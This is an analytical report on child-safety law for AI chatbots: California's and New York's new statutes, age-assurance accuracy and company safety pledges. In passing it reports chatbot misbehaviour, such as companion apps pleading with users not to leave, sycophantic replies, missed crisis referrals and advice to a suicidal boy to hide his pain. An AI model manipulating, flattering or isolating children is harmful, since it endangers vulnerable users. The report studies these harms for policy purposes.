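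**Safety policy.** The operator must publish a general description of how the chatbot prevents these harms and responds to them.

**Crisis protocol.** The chatbot must refer a child at risk to a crisis service. If the operator determines that suicide or self-harm is a credible and imminent threat, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent. The operator can withhold the alert if telling the parent could put the child in serious danger. The duty to alert or connect applies only if the operator makes that determination, so it doesn't apply when the system misses the warning signs.

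**Defaults and parental controls.** Memory and push notifications are off by default, and use stops after one hour per session or two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator may leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it adds controls that stop memory from weakening other safeguards. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16.

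The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support and discouraging breaks. The last would cover the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye on companion apps. Britain's Children's Code doesn't clearly forbid such pleas.

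The legislature removed some stronger provisions from earlier versions of the bill, including a general duty not to expose minors to an unreasonable risk of harm, punitive damages and a requirement that the attorney general report publicly on the audits every year. In April, business groups had said they opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, although the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction".

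### Who chooses the auditor, and what happens after a bad audit

The operator chooses and pays its own auditor. A separate law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets rules for auditors' independence. An auditor can't review its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement, but a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who has worked for the operator on the audit's subject within the previous 12 months.

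From 2029, AI auditors must register with a state agency. They must describe their methods and list any accreditations, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. Toy testing laboratories face a stricter rule, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission has to accept them before their tests count.

Operators of existing chatbots have until January 1, 2029, to complete their first audit. A chatbot launched after that date needs an audit before release. After the first audit, each chatbot needs another every two years, and before any substantial modification that the operator's own risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children. The operator therefore largely decides whether a change needs an outside audit.

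Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, the group that did worst in the Singapore team's tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users.

An auditor checks whether the operator has policies and controls that comply with the law, and whether it follows them. The auditor's report must cover how the operator tested its safeguards, but the law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot.

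The law sets no pass mark, and a bad audit doesn't automatically keep a chatbot off the market. The auditor lists the deficiencies and suggests remedies where appropriate. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", although the operator may redact trade secrets.

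Any penalty requires a lawsuit. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and the attorney general can ask a court to order changes. Families can sue for actual harm, but a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress.

### New York's twelve banned features

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that New York's legislature passed S9051B unanimously, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. The table paraphrases the list in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) and adds an invented example of each item.

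| Banned feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | "I missed you today" |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your best friend, I'd say no" |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when asked | "Blue is my favourite colour too" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I talk to" |
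| Raising the user's emotions without a prompt | Asking a girl who wants help with fractions whether she feels lonely |
| Using personal or health details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Asking on Thursday about Monday's quarrel |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | A persona that denies being a program |
| Other companion-like or deceptive features that the attorney general bans by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
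| Promoting or helping with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praising a child for skipping meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safeguards | Prolonging a conversation that a safeguard should have ended |
| Sexually explicit content | Sexual role-play |

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in writing or speech, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion. It exempts internal business tools, as well as customer service, research and technical chatbots that can't discuss anything else. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no ruling has yet settled whether the law covers general assistants, but the wording is broad enough to include them.

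Operators can't offer the banned features to a user until they have determined that the user is not a minor. They can accept a self-declared age only if the user claims to be under 18. Adults who don't complete a check will therefore get the children's version.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the company to give up its profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The bill and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) both give a start date of January 1, 2027, but Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June 1.

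California requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent bad replies, whereas New York bans features that produce them "at any point" in a conversation. Because a chatbot's replies vary, no operator can guarantee that its chatbot will never flatter a child. A court may have to decide whether a single flattering reply is a "design feature" or just a mistake.

### One assistant under both laws

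Suppose a general assistant remembers past chats, accepts users aged 13 and over, and gets a new model every month. Its operator earns more than $500 million a year. Late at night, a 14-year-old boy tells the assistant that he can't sleep and that nobody likes him.

**In New York**, the assistant can answer kindly and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts. It can probably ask what happened, since he raised the subject. It can't say that it worries about him or call itself his friend, and it can't ask the next night whether he feels better.

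That last restriction could backfire. If he drops hints about suicide over several evenings, the operator apparently can't use Monday's remark to interpret Wednesday's, because the ban on using old personal details has no exception for safety. Teenagers often disclose suicidal thoughts this way. California avoids the problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

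**In California**, the operator must do the following:

- determine his age from January 2027, or prepare to treat every user as a child
- from July 2027, switch off his memory and notifications by default, limit his time and run the crisis protocol
- assess the risks before each monthly release that materially changes how the assistant works or performs
- test by January 2028, with real children and parents, whether they can find and use the safety features
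- complete its first audit by January 2029

If the operator negligently left the time limit off for 10,000 children, California could seek up to $50 million. The New York law doesn't say how to count violations, but if a court counted one per child, the maximum for giving 10,000 children there a banned feature would be $250 million.

The simplest way to comply in both states would be to build one restricted version for minors that has no long-term memory, doesn't claim to have feelings and avoids praise. It might suit the boy as a homework tool, but he might also find it so cold that he looks for a product with fewer safeguards.

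### Other states, Australia and the EU

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Laws in Washington, Oregon, Georgia and several other states listed by ITIF require crisis referrals, as SB 243 does. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, Eichen and Leong report. ITIF says Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits points or rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep users engaged.

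Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes, which eSafety can enforce. Codes in force since March 2026 require companies to keep chatbots from giving children sexually explicit material or content that encourages self-harm.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way likely to cause significant harm. Its strictest checks before sale apply to a list of high-risk uses, which doesn't include companionship for children. A planned Digital Fairness Act, on which the European Commission consulted in 2025, could add limits on manipulative and addictive design. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

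### Bills in Congress, and the threat to state laws

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for people under 18 and require age verification to enforce the ban. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. According to ITIF, the House in June passed the KIDS Act, a wider package on children's online safety that includes rules on crisis referrals by chatbots.

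The *SAFE KIDS Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by John Curtis and Adam Schiff, is the closest to Adam's Law and lists very similar harms. It is broader in some ways, since it covers most chatbots instead of only companions and requires a new risk assessment every year even if nothing has changed. But several of its bans apply only when a company acts "knowingly or recklessly", which would be harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable measures.

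*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI in late October and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it. Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but said the administration's proposal for a federal override should spare child-safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the main threats to the California and New York laws are a court ruling or an act of Congress.

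### The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's objections

ITIF published its critique in August 2026, before either governor had signed. It wants parents to decide most of these questions, with the help of better controls and an optional setting on each device that identifies the user as a child. It objects particularly to time limits, warning notices and bans on flattery.

ITIF argues that sycophancy is too vague to ban because one user may hear "please" and "thank you" as politeness and another as flattery. California's final wording partly addresses this objection, since it forbids only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". New York's final law does not address it. That law covers any replies that "engage in" flattery, whereas the draft ITIF criticised covered replies that "prioritize" it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit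 that studies data protection, told Levy it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

ITIF also points out that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad. This preference is a poor reason to give one to a child, because Cheng and colleagues found that such chatbots also make people worse at judging their own quarrels.

ITIF says that with time limits, governments would override parents and children would open more accounts. California's limits are defaults that a parent can raise, but a 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account is limited to two hours a day. The limit applies to each operator separately, so she can switch to another company's chatbot when her time runs out.

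ITIF's claim that most users ignore warning notices is better supported. Labelling replies as AI-written made no difference in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so California and New York were right to go beyond the reminders in their earlier laws.

The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover tutoring and language-learning tools. The final exemptions may not fully solve this, because a maths tutoring chatbot that can also chat about football isn't exempt. It might break the law by calling itself "your tutor", which implies a professional relationship.

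Supporters reply that the simulated relationship itself is the danger. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the bill as a ban on features that "simulate companionship". The sponsor's memo, quoted in Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), describes chatbots that act sad when a child tries to leave. Parental controls may not be enough because many parents don't know their child has used a companion app, as the Australian survey found.

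### An assessment is not an approval

Unlike a drug company, which submits its evidence to a regulator, a chatbot operator doesn't have to submit California's risk assessment to anyone. Suppose the operator's own tests show that its assistant fails to offer crisis help in a quarter of the cases that call for it. Under Adam's Law, the operator records the result, takes measures it considers reasonable and releases the assistant. If the measures were inadequate, a prosecutor or a family has to discover that later and prove it in court. Under an approval system, the operator would have to persuade a regulator that the measures were adequate before releasing the assistant.

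| Question | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) | Medicines (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety? | The operator documents the risks, but a prosecutor or family must prove a violation | Nobody in advance, and the attorney general must prove a violation | The company that wants to sell the drug |
| To what standard? | Reasonable measures against four kinds of harm and 14 behaviours | No banned features for minors | Strong evidence that the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks |
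| Who does the testing? | The operator, with audits of its compliance from 2029 | Nobody has to test | The company, with FDA reviewing the data |
| What triggers a new test? | A substantial modification | Nothing | A new ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of giving the drug |
| What follows failure? | Possible penalties, lawsuits or a court order | Possible penalties or a court order | No approval, or action after sale |

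California gives nobody a chance to object to a chatbot before its release, whereas even the weak American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA that chance with medicines. The audits required before some releases from 2029 come closer, but the auditor cannot block a launch.

An assessment has two advantages over approval. It doesn't delay urgent fixes, and it leaves a record. A company that wrote down a danger and released the chatbot anyway will find it hard to claim ignorance, and may face the higher penalty for an intentional violation.

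The record also gives a cautious company a reason to limit its testing. The law requires a summary of "any evaluation" of each harm but sets no minimum number of conversations, no required ages for simulated users and no maximum failure rate. An operator could run 50 short, polite conversations, find no failures and report that in its assessment. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

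## Age assurance and its errors

From 2027, chatbot operators in California and New York will have to work out which users are children, or treat everyone as a child. Every method of age assurance (establishing a user's age or age range) makes mistakes. An operator can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of another or by asking users for more personal information.

### Six ways to find out a user's age

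The simplest method is to ask users for their birth date without checking it. Many nine-year-olds use chatbots despite the usual minimum age of 13, so asking doesn't keep young children out. It can still identify children who answer honestly. For example, ChatGPT automatically adds safeguards for teenagers who give an age under 18 when they sign up.

An identity document is the most reliable way to check a user's age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and often takes a live selfie so that the checking company can match the two faces. The company gets an official date of birth and can pass on only whether the user is old enough. This works well for confirming that someone is an adult, but is much less useful for telling a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, because many children have no such document.

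Facial age estimation doesn't require identity documents or need to identify the user. A model trained on faces of known age analyses a photo and returns either an estimated age or a yes or no on whether the person is old enough. Errors of two or three years are normal because people of the same age look different. A few companies estimate age from hand movements or voices instead, but these methods are less mature.

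An operator can also use a model to predict a user's age group from their behaviour or writing, including the topics they discuss and the hours when they are online. The user doesn't have to do anything. But a new account provides little information, and the model may mistake a teacher who spends her evenings asking about school algebra for a pupil.

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, Eichen and Leong explain, the operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account on a phone or computer. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request an age signal, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. A chatbot company can therefore comply without collecting face scans or passports.

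The signal is only as accurate as the age entered at setup, and on a shared family tablet it gives the account holder's age even if someone else is typing. It also may not cover a chatbot opened in a web browser. For those cases, California's attorney general has proposed rules that would accept facial estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs but reject self-declared age. California could therefore reject a birth date typed into a website but accept an age that a child entered when setting up a phone.

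A cryptographic proof reveals the least about the user. Suppose a bank has checked a woman's documents and put a digitally signed record of her birth date on her phone. When a chatbot asks whether she is an adult, the phone calculates a proof that the signed date was at least 18 years ago. The chatbot's operator can verify the proof without learning the date or her name. But the proof doesn't show who is holding the phone, and somebody has to check her age properly first. A facial estimate isn't currently good enough for issuing such a record, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025).

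### How accurate is facial estimation?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests any age-estimation algorithm that a developer submits. One of its measures is how often an algorithm estimates that a minor is 25 or older. This measure is modeled on "Challenge 25", a policy under which British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are 18. In the first round, in May 2024, the rate on good-quality photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by the update of May 15, 2026, the best algorithm, from the German company Dermalog, had reached 1.7%.

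That is a good result for a shop that sells alcohol, but many chatbot rules require finer distinctions. In October 2024 an algorithm from the British company Yoti had the lowest average error for children aged 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, but it correctly placed only 57% of them in that age group and let through 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 (Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*).

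Accuracy also depends heavily on the picture. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a NIST report last updated in August 2025, covers tests of algorithms on mugshots, visa photographs and other official pictures. For people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm's average error was 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. NIST didn't test live sessions in which people can retake the picture, or the effects of make-up and disguises, so its results may not apply to teenagers using their phones in poor light.

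Australia's trial came closer to real use. The government paid the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies age-check products, to run it. Most of the people in the facial age estimation tests were school students. The table shows how often the systems accepted people as old enough for two age limits, 13+ (seven providers) and 16+ (six providers).

| True age | Accepted as 13 or over | Accepted as 16 or over |
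|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under-13s) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 98% |

The systems performed poorly, accepting nearly two-thirds of 12-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds as 13 or over. The 16+ figures would have been even worse if the Age Check Certification Scheme had included two providers that consistently did badly. The scheme also states in its report that systems "reliably" reject children of 11 and 12 at the 13+ limit, which I can't reconcile with its own table.

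If a system were equally likely to guess too high or too low, it would accept at most about half of 15-year-olds as 16 or over. These systems accepted 73%, so they must have tended to overestimate children's ages, which is the dangerous direction of error for child safety. Operators can correct for this by requiring a higher estimated age, but they will then reject more people who are old enough.

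### Sex, skin tone and place of birth

Errors vary between groups. Hanaoka (2025) reported in *FATE*, a set of NIST slides, that average errors on good-quality photographs ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa, and were generally larger for women than for men. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Some of these gaps are closing. In February 2026 an algorithm from the American company ROC cut the lowest error for South Asian women to 2.5 years (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*).

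A larger average error doesn't always mean more rejections. In the May 2026 update, the Onfido algorithm wrongly judged 6.0% of females and 12.8% of males too young, so it would have turned away eligible men about twice as often as eligible women. Both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for those with the darkest skin, 18% higher than for the lightest. Darker skin reflects less light, so the camera captures less detail, and developers have often trained their models on too few dark-skinned faces. The Age Check Certification Scheme called the gap acceptable because each group's error was within about 20% of the average.

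An average error also doesn't show whether a system guesses too high or too low. Elsewhere in its report, the Age Check Certification Scheme records that systems more often accepted underage users with darker skin as old enough, so those children would lose protection. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian's analysis of the trial data found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, with mistakes in both directions. The trial found no statistically significant disadvantage for Indigenous Australians, but it tested too few of them to rule one out.

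### Why mistakes cluster near 18

A system that is usually wrong by two or three years will rarely mistake a ten-year-old for an adult, but will often misjudge a 17-year-old. If its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 2.4 years (about what the Australian trial measured for people aged 18 to 20), the standard deviation is about three years. The table shows the share of people such a system would accept, on their birthday, at three thresholds.

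| True age | Estimated at 18 or over | Estimated at 21 or over | Estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 63% | 25% | 2% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

With the threshold at 18, the system admits more than a third of 17-year-olds and blocks more than a third of 19-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds but sends most people in their early twenties to another check.

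The gap between the legal age and the threshold is called a buffer. For example, the Age Check Certification Scheme suggests that an adults-only service might accept anyone whose estimated age is 21 or over, refuse those under 15 and ask everyone in between for more evidence. Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* reports that, with such a buffer, estimation might match a check of the birth date on an identity card. A buffer is harder to use for an age limit of 13, because children in the uncertain range seldom have an identity card.

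### A million users

Behavioural prediction involves the same choice. Suppose a hypothetical app has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and a system that flags 90% of the minors but also wrongly flags 8% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors, misses 10,000, and wrongly flags 72,000 of the 900,000 adults. So 44% of the 162,000 people it flags are adults.

The operator could truthfully claim that the system classifies 92% of users correctly, even though nearly half of its flags are wrong. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults produces many wrong flags. On an app where only 2% of users were minors, the same system would flag 18,000 minors and 78,400 adults, so 81% of its flags would be wrong.

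The operator can move the threshold to catch more minors. The next table shows the approximate effect if the system's scores for minors and adults follow separate bell curves of the same width.

| Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 27,000 (3%) | 25% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 72,000 (8%) | 44% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 135,000 (15%) | 59% |
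| 99% | 1,000 | 324,000 (36%) | 77% |

As the system catches a larger share of minors, it flags more adults for each extra minor caught. Raising the share from 80% to 90% flags four or five extra adults per extra minor, and raising it from 95% to 99% flags about 47. Only a better system, or a second check for the people it flags, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The right threshold for flagging a user as a minor depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Wrongly flagging 72,000 adults is a nuisance if they get a slightly more cautious chatbot and can correct the mistake with a selfie, but a serious problem if they lose the service altogether. Missing a minor matters more when the adult version offers sexual role-play than when it is nearly the same as the version for minors.

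### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, how use changes over time and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says it also chooses the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age.

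An adult placed in the teenage version can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, and stops predicting the age of anyone who completes the check. An adult who declines can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage restrictions.

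OpenAI concedes that the system "is not perfect" but has published no error rate. The only figure comes from an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised by The Decoder and Sherwood News, which said the system wrongly classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage weekly users at about 100 million, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The error became public during a dispute over a planned "Adult Mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the mode, and the company postponed its launch.

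The 12% miss rate may well have changed since. OpenAI could catch nearly every minor by flagging a third of its adult users, so outsiders also need to know the share of adults wrongly flagged. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, but nobody outside the company knows how many there are. I think OpenAI should publish both rates, broken down by age, because a system that misses 12% of all minors could be missing very few 13-year-olds and a great many 17-year-olds, and the two groups don't face the same risk.

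### Privacy, breaches and people without documents

Age checks meant for children also have to check adults. A person may tell a chatbot about an illness or an affair because nobody has asked who they are. OpenAI acknowledged "a privacy compromise for adults" when it announced its plans for age checks, but called it a worthwhile trade, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Predicting age spares most adults from handing over a document, but it involves analysing how they use the product, including what they talk about.

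Age checks can be designed so that the operator never sees the evidence. Persona does not pass the user's document to OpenAI, some facial systems run entirely on the user's phone, and a cryptographic proof can hide even the birth date. These designs address the concern where companies use them, but users mostly have to trust that they do. Preliminary findings from the Australian trial included "concerning evidence" that some providers wanted too much personal information (Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*).

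Stored documents can also leak. Deleting them within seven days limits how many a thief could take at any one time, but some could still be stolen. *Growing Up in the Online World* (2026), from the British internet policy think tank FIPR, warns that if people get used to showing their face or bank card to every website, a hostile site can pose as one more age check and steal the data. Reusable proofs would help because a user would go through the full check once and then present only the result. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes several products of this kind, including one from Yoti.

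The Age Check Certification Scheme says Indigenous Australians, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to hold identity documents, and recommends facial age estimation as an alternative. But estimation may also work less well for some of the same people. A 19-year-old Indigenous woman who has no passport and whose age the system misjudges could fail both checks. FIPR argues that such errors shut already marginalised people out of democratic life. That concern is stronger for social media than for companion apps, but it would apply to general assistants if people came to depend on them for work or for dealing with officials.

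These objections are strongest against a rule that locks out anyone who can't prove their age. They are much weaker if adults who can't do so still get a useful chatbot, so operators have a reason to make the children's version acceptable to adults.

### Evasion in Britain and Australia

Age rules for chatbots are too new to have produced much evidence, so the best comparison is with age rules for pornography and social media. In the month after Britain's age-check duties took effect in July 2025, sites that ignored them had large increases in British visitors, according to CSMaP. Some users in American states with similar laws also moved to sites without checks. Visitor numbers don't separate children from adults who didn't want to identify themselves, so they can't be used to work out how many of the people avoiding the checks were minors.

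Australia has barred under-16s from major social media platforms since December 2025. Briefly's *Australia wants to sell its social media ban to the world* reports that the country's online safety regulator found more than two-thirds of teenagers were still on them, and that many parents said the platforms had never asked for proof of age. When the consultancy KJR Labs opened 50 test accounts with a stated age of 16, the youngest allowed, the platforms asked for proof on none of them (Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring big social in line with Australian law*). The platforms instead profiled users from their data, which can hardly work on the day someone opens an account.

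Most of this happens because nobody checks children's ages, rather than because children evade a check. The Australian results are therefore good evidence that a legal duty achieves little if companies can meet it with a typed birth date and some profiling. They do little to show that age checks can't work.

An imperfect age check is probably still useful, since an eight-year-old will give up sooner than a determined 16-year-old. But the 16-year-old may matter more, because he is more likely to move to a product with hardly any safeguards, as CSMaP warns. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors carries the same risk for teenagers who were attached to its personas.

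### What a shop or pharmacy does with a customer's age

A shop assistant selling wine looks at the customer and, if in doubt, asks for ID. The assistant reads the birth date, can compare the photograph with the customer's face, and hands the ID back. The shop normally keeps no copy. An online check has to recreate this with a camera and a database, and after one successful check the account can stay open for years, whoever uses it.

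An age check is enough for wine because the rule is simply that adults may buy it and children may not. Lawmakers could treat romantic companion chatbots the same way. Andrews's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reports that Megan Garcia asked the Senate for roughly this in her testimony, with proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Teenagers would lose much more if they were barred from general assistants, which most of them use for schoolwork.

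A pharmacist who learns that a patient is nine can look up whether a drug is approved for that age and at what dose, if the company has studied it in children. But a chatbot operator that learns a user is 13 can only move her to its teen version, which may not have been shown to be safe.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens using accounts registered to teenagers, so OpenAI already had the right age group. Better age prediction wouldn't have prevented the missed crisis referrals the testers reported.

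Adult users can be vulnerable too. Adam Raine's father, Matthew, told the same Senate hearing that he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. OpenAI currently moves an account from the teenage version to the adult one once a verified birth date shows that its owner has turned 18, even if the owner was confiding suicidal thoughts at 17.

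## Company pledges and whether they are kept

When OpenAI began predicting its users' ages in January 2026, no American law required it to. Many of the protections that children now have on chatbots began as voluntary company decisions like this one. Companies also make safety promises jointly. In the ten weeks before December 4, 2026, OpenAI signed at least four joint pledges, only one of them mainly about children. Promises are easy to make, so their value depends on whether anyone can tell when a company has broken one.

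### What makes a pledge checkable

If a chatbot company promised to put children's wellbeing first, nobody could prove that it had broken its word. A more specific promise could be checked. For example, the company could promise that by March 1 its chatbot will offer a crisis line in at least 95% of test conversations in which a simulated 14-year-old reveals thoughts of suicide. A named university would run 3,000 of these conversations and publish the result, and the company would close the chatbot to minors if it failed.

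The second promise has a specific act, a deadline, a measure, an outside checker and a penalty. A company with no deadline can say it is "working on it" for years. Without a measure, honest people can disagree about whether it has finished, and without an outside checker only the company knows. The penalty matters most when the company would lose users by keeping the promise.

In the United States, breaking a voluntary pledge can lead to a legal penalty, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. In 2014 Snapchat settled a commission case over its claim that messages would disappear. This only works for definite claims that a court can check, such as whether a message disappeared. A court would struggle to decide whether a company was really "committed to" child safety.

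### Thorn's principles on child sexual abuse material

In 2024 two nonprofits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, published a set of principles called Safety by Design for Generative AI. Eleven companies have committed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The three principles cover developing, releasing and maintaining a model, and each has three sub-principles.

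The first sub-principle commits companies to detecting and removing child sexual abuse material from their training data and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. A model trained on such images can produce more of them. A model can also produce them by combining adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children, and the companies promise to address that risk too.

The companies pledged fairly specific acts, and each also agreed to report its progress regularly. But the first annual report on all 11, Portnoff and Simpson's *Safety by Design* (2025), relies on what the companies chose to tell Thorn, which did not verify or audit any of it. Each company could answer a survey or point to a report it had already published. Five pointed to existing reports, though some of them also answered the survey.

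Thorn looked for gaps between a company's promises and its actions only where the company agreed to the analysis, and a company could agree for some sub-principles and not others. If the report lists no gap for a company, the company may have kept all its promises, or Thorn may not have checked all of them.

Self-reported figures on training data are hard to interpret because a company could truthfully report checking 100% of its datasets even if its filter missed half of all abusive images. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported checking 100% of its datasets and finding no abuse material. It said its tool for detecting sexual content was about 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools were generally worse. Mistral AI also reported checking 100% but declined to say how accurate its filters were.

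Google said that in 2025 it had found "a number of instances" in its training datasets before using the data, and had reported what it found to the American clearing house for such material. It did not say how many instances there were. This may still be the most reassuring answer in the group, because Google is evidently running a check that finds something.

In answers covering almost the whole first year of the pledge, Anthropic reported that it was still setting up a system to compare training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. The delay matters less than it would for a company that makes image generators, because Anthropic released no models that produce images, video or audio in that period.

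Meta said it filtered all its research data except datasets that people had fully reviewed and datasets from platforms with adequate safeguards. In judging those safeguards, Meta considers, among other things, whether a platform publicly says it screens for abuse material, so Meta's report depends partly on what other companies say about themselves.

Portnoff and Simpson correctly found no gap on training data for Civitai and Invoke, which don't develop their own models. But these two results aren't evidence of how well the pledge works, because the companies had no training data to clean.

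The principles cover sexual abuse and exploitation but not self-harm, flattery or dependence, so a company could keep every promise and still run a chatbot that advises a suicidal boy to hide his pain from his mother. The 11 companies also do not include Character.AI, Replika or xAI (the maker of Grok), three of the companies whose products did badly in the Singapore team's tests of suicidal conversations.

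### The White House commitments of 2023

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep their pledges concerns an older, broader pledge. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on models' limitations.

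*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the original text. A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

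Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, meaning that on average they could document only about half of what they had promised.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Several don't mainly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights suited them badly. But Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had released, which is likely to show them in a good light. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the documented work the companies would have done without the pledge. The 53% is best read as the share of the pledge that companies could show they had met, and the pledge's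 actual effect could be much smaller.

The results include very little about children. The companies committed "generally" to a list of aims that included protecting children, and this became one of 30 indicators. Because the score was only yes or no, a company that had taken modest steps could earn the same point as one that had redesigned its product.

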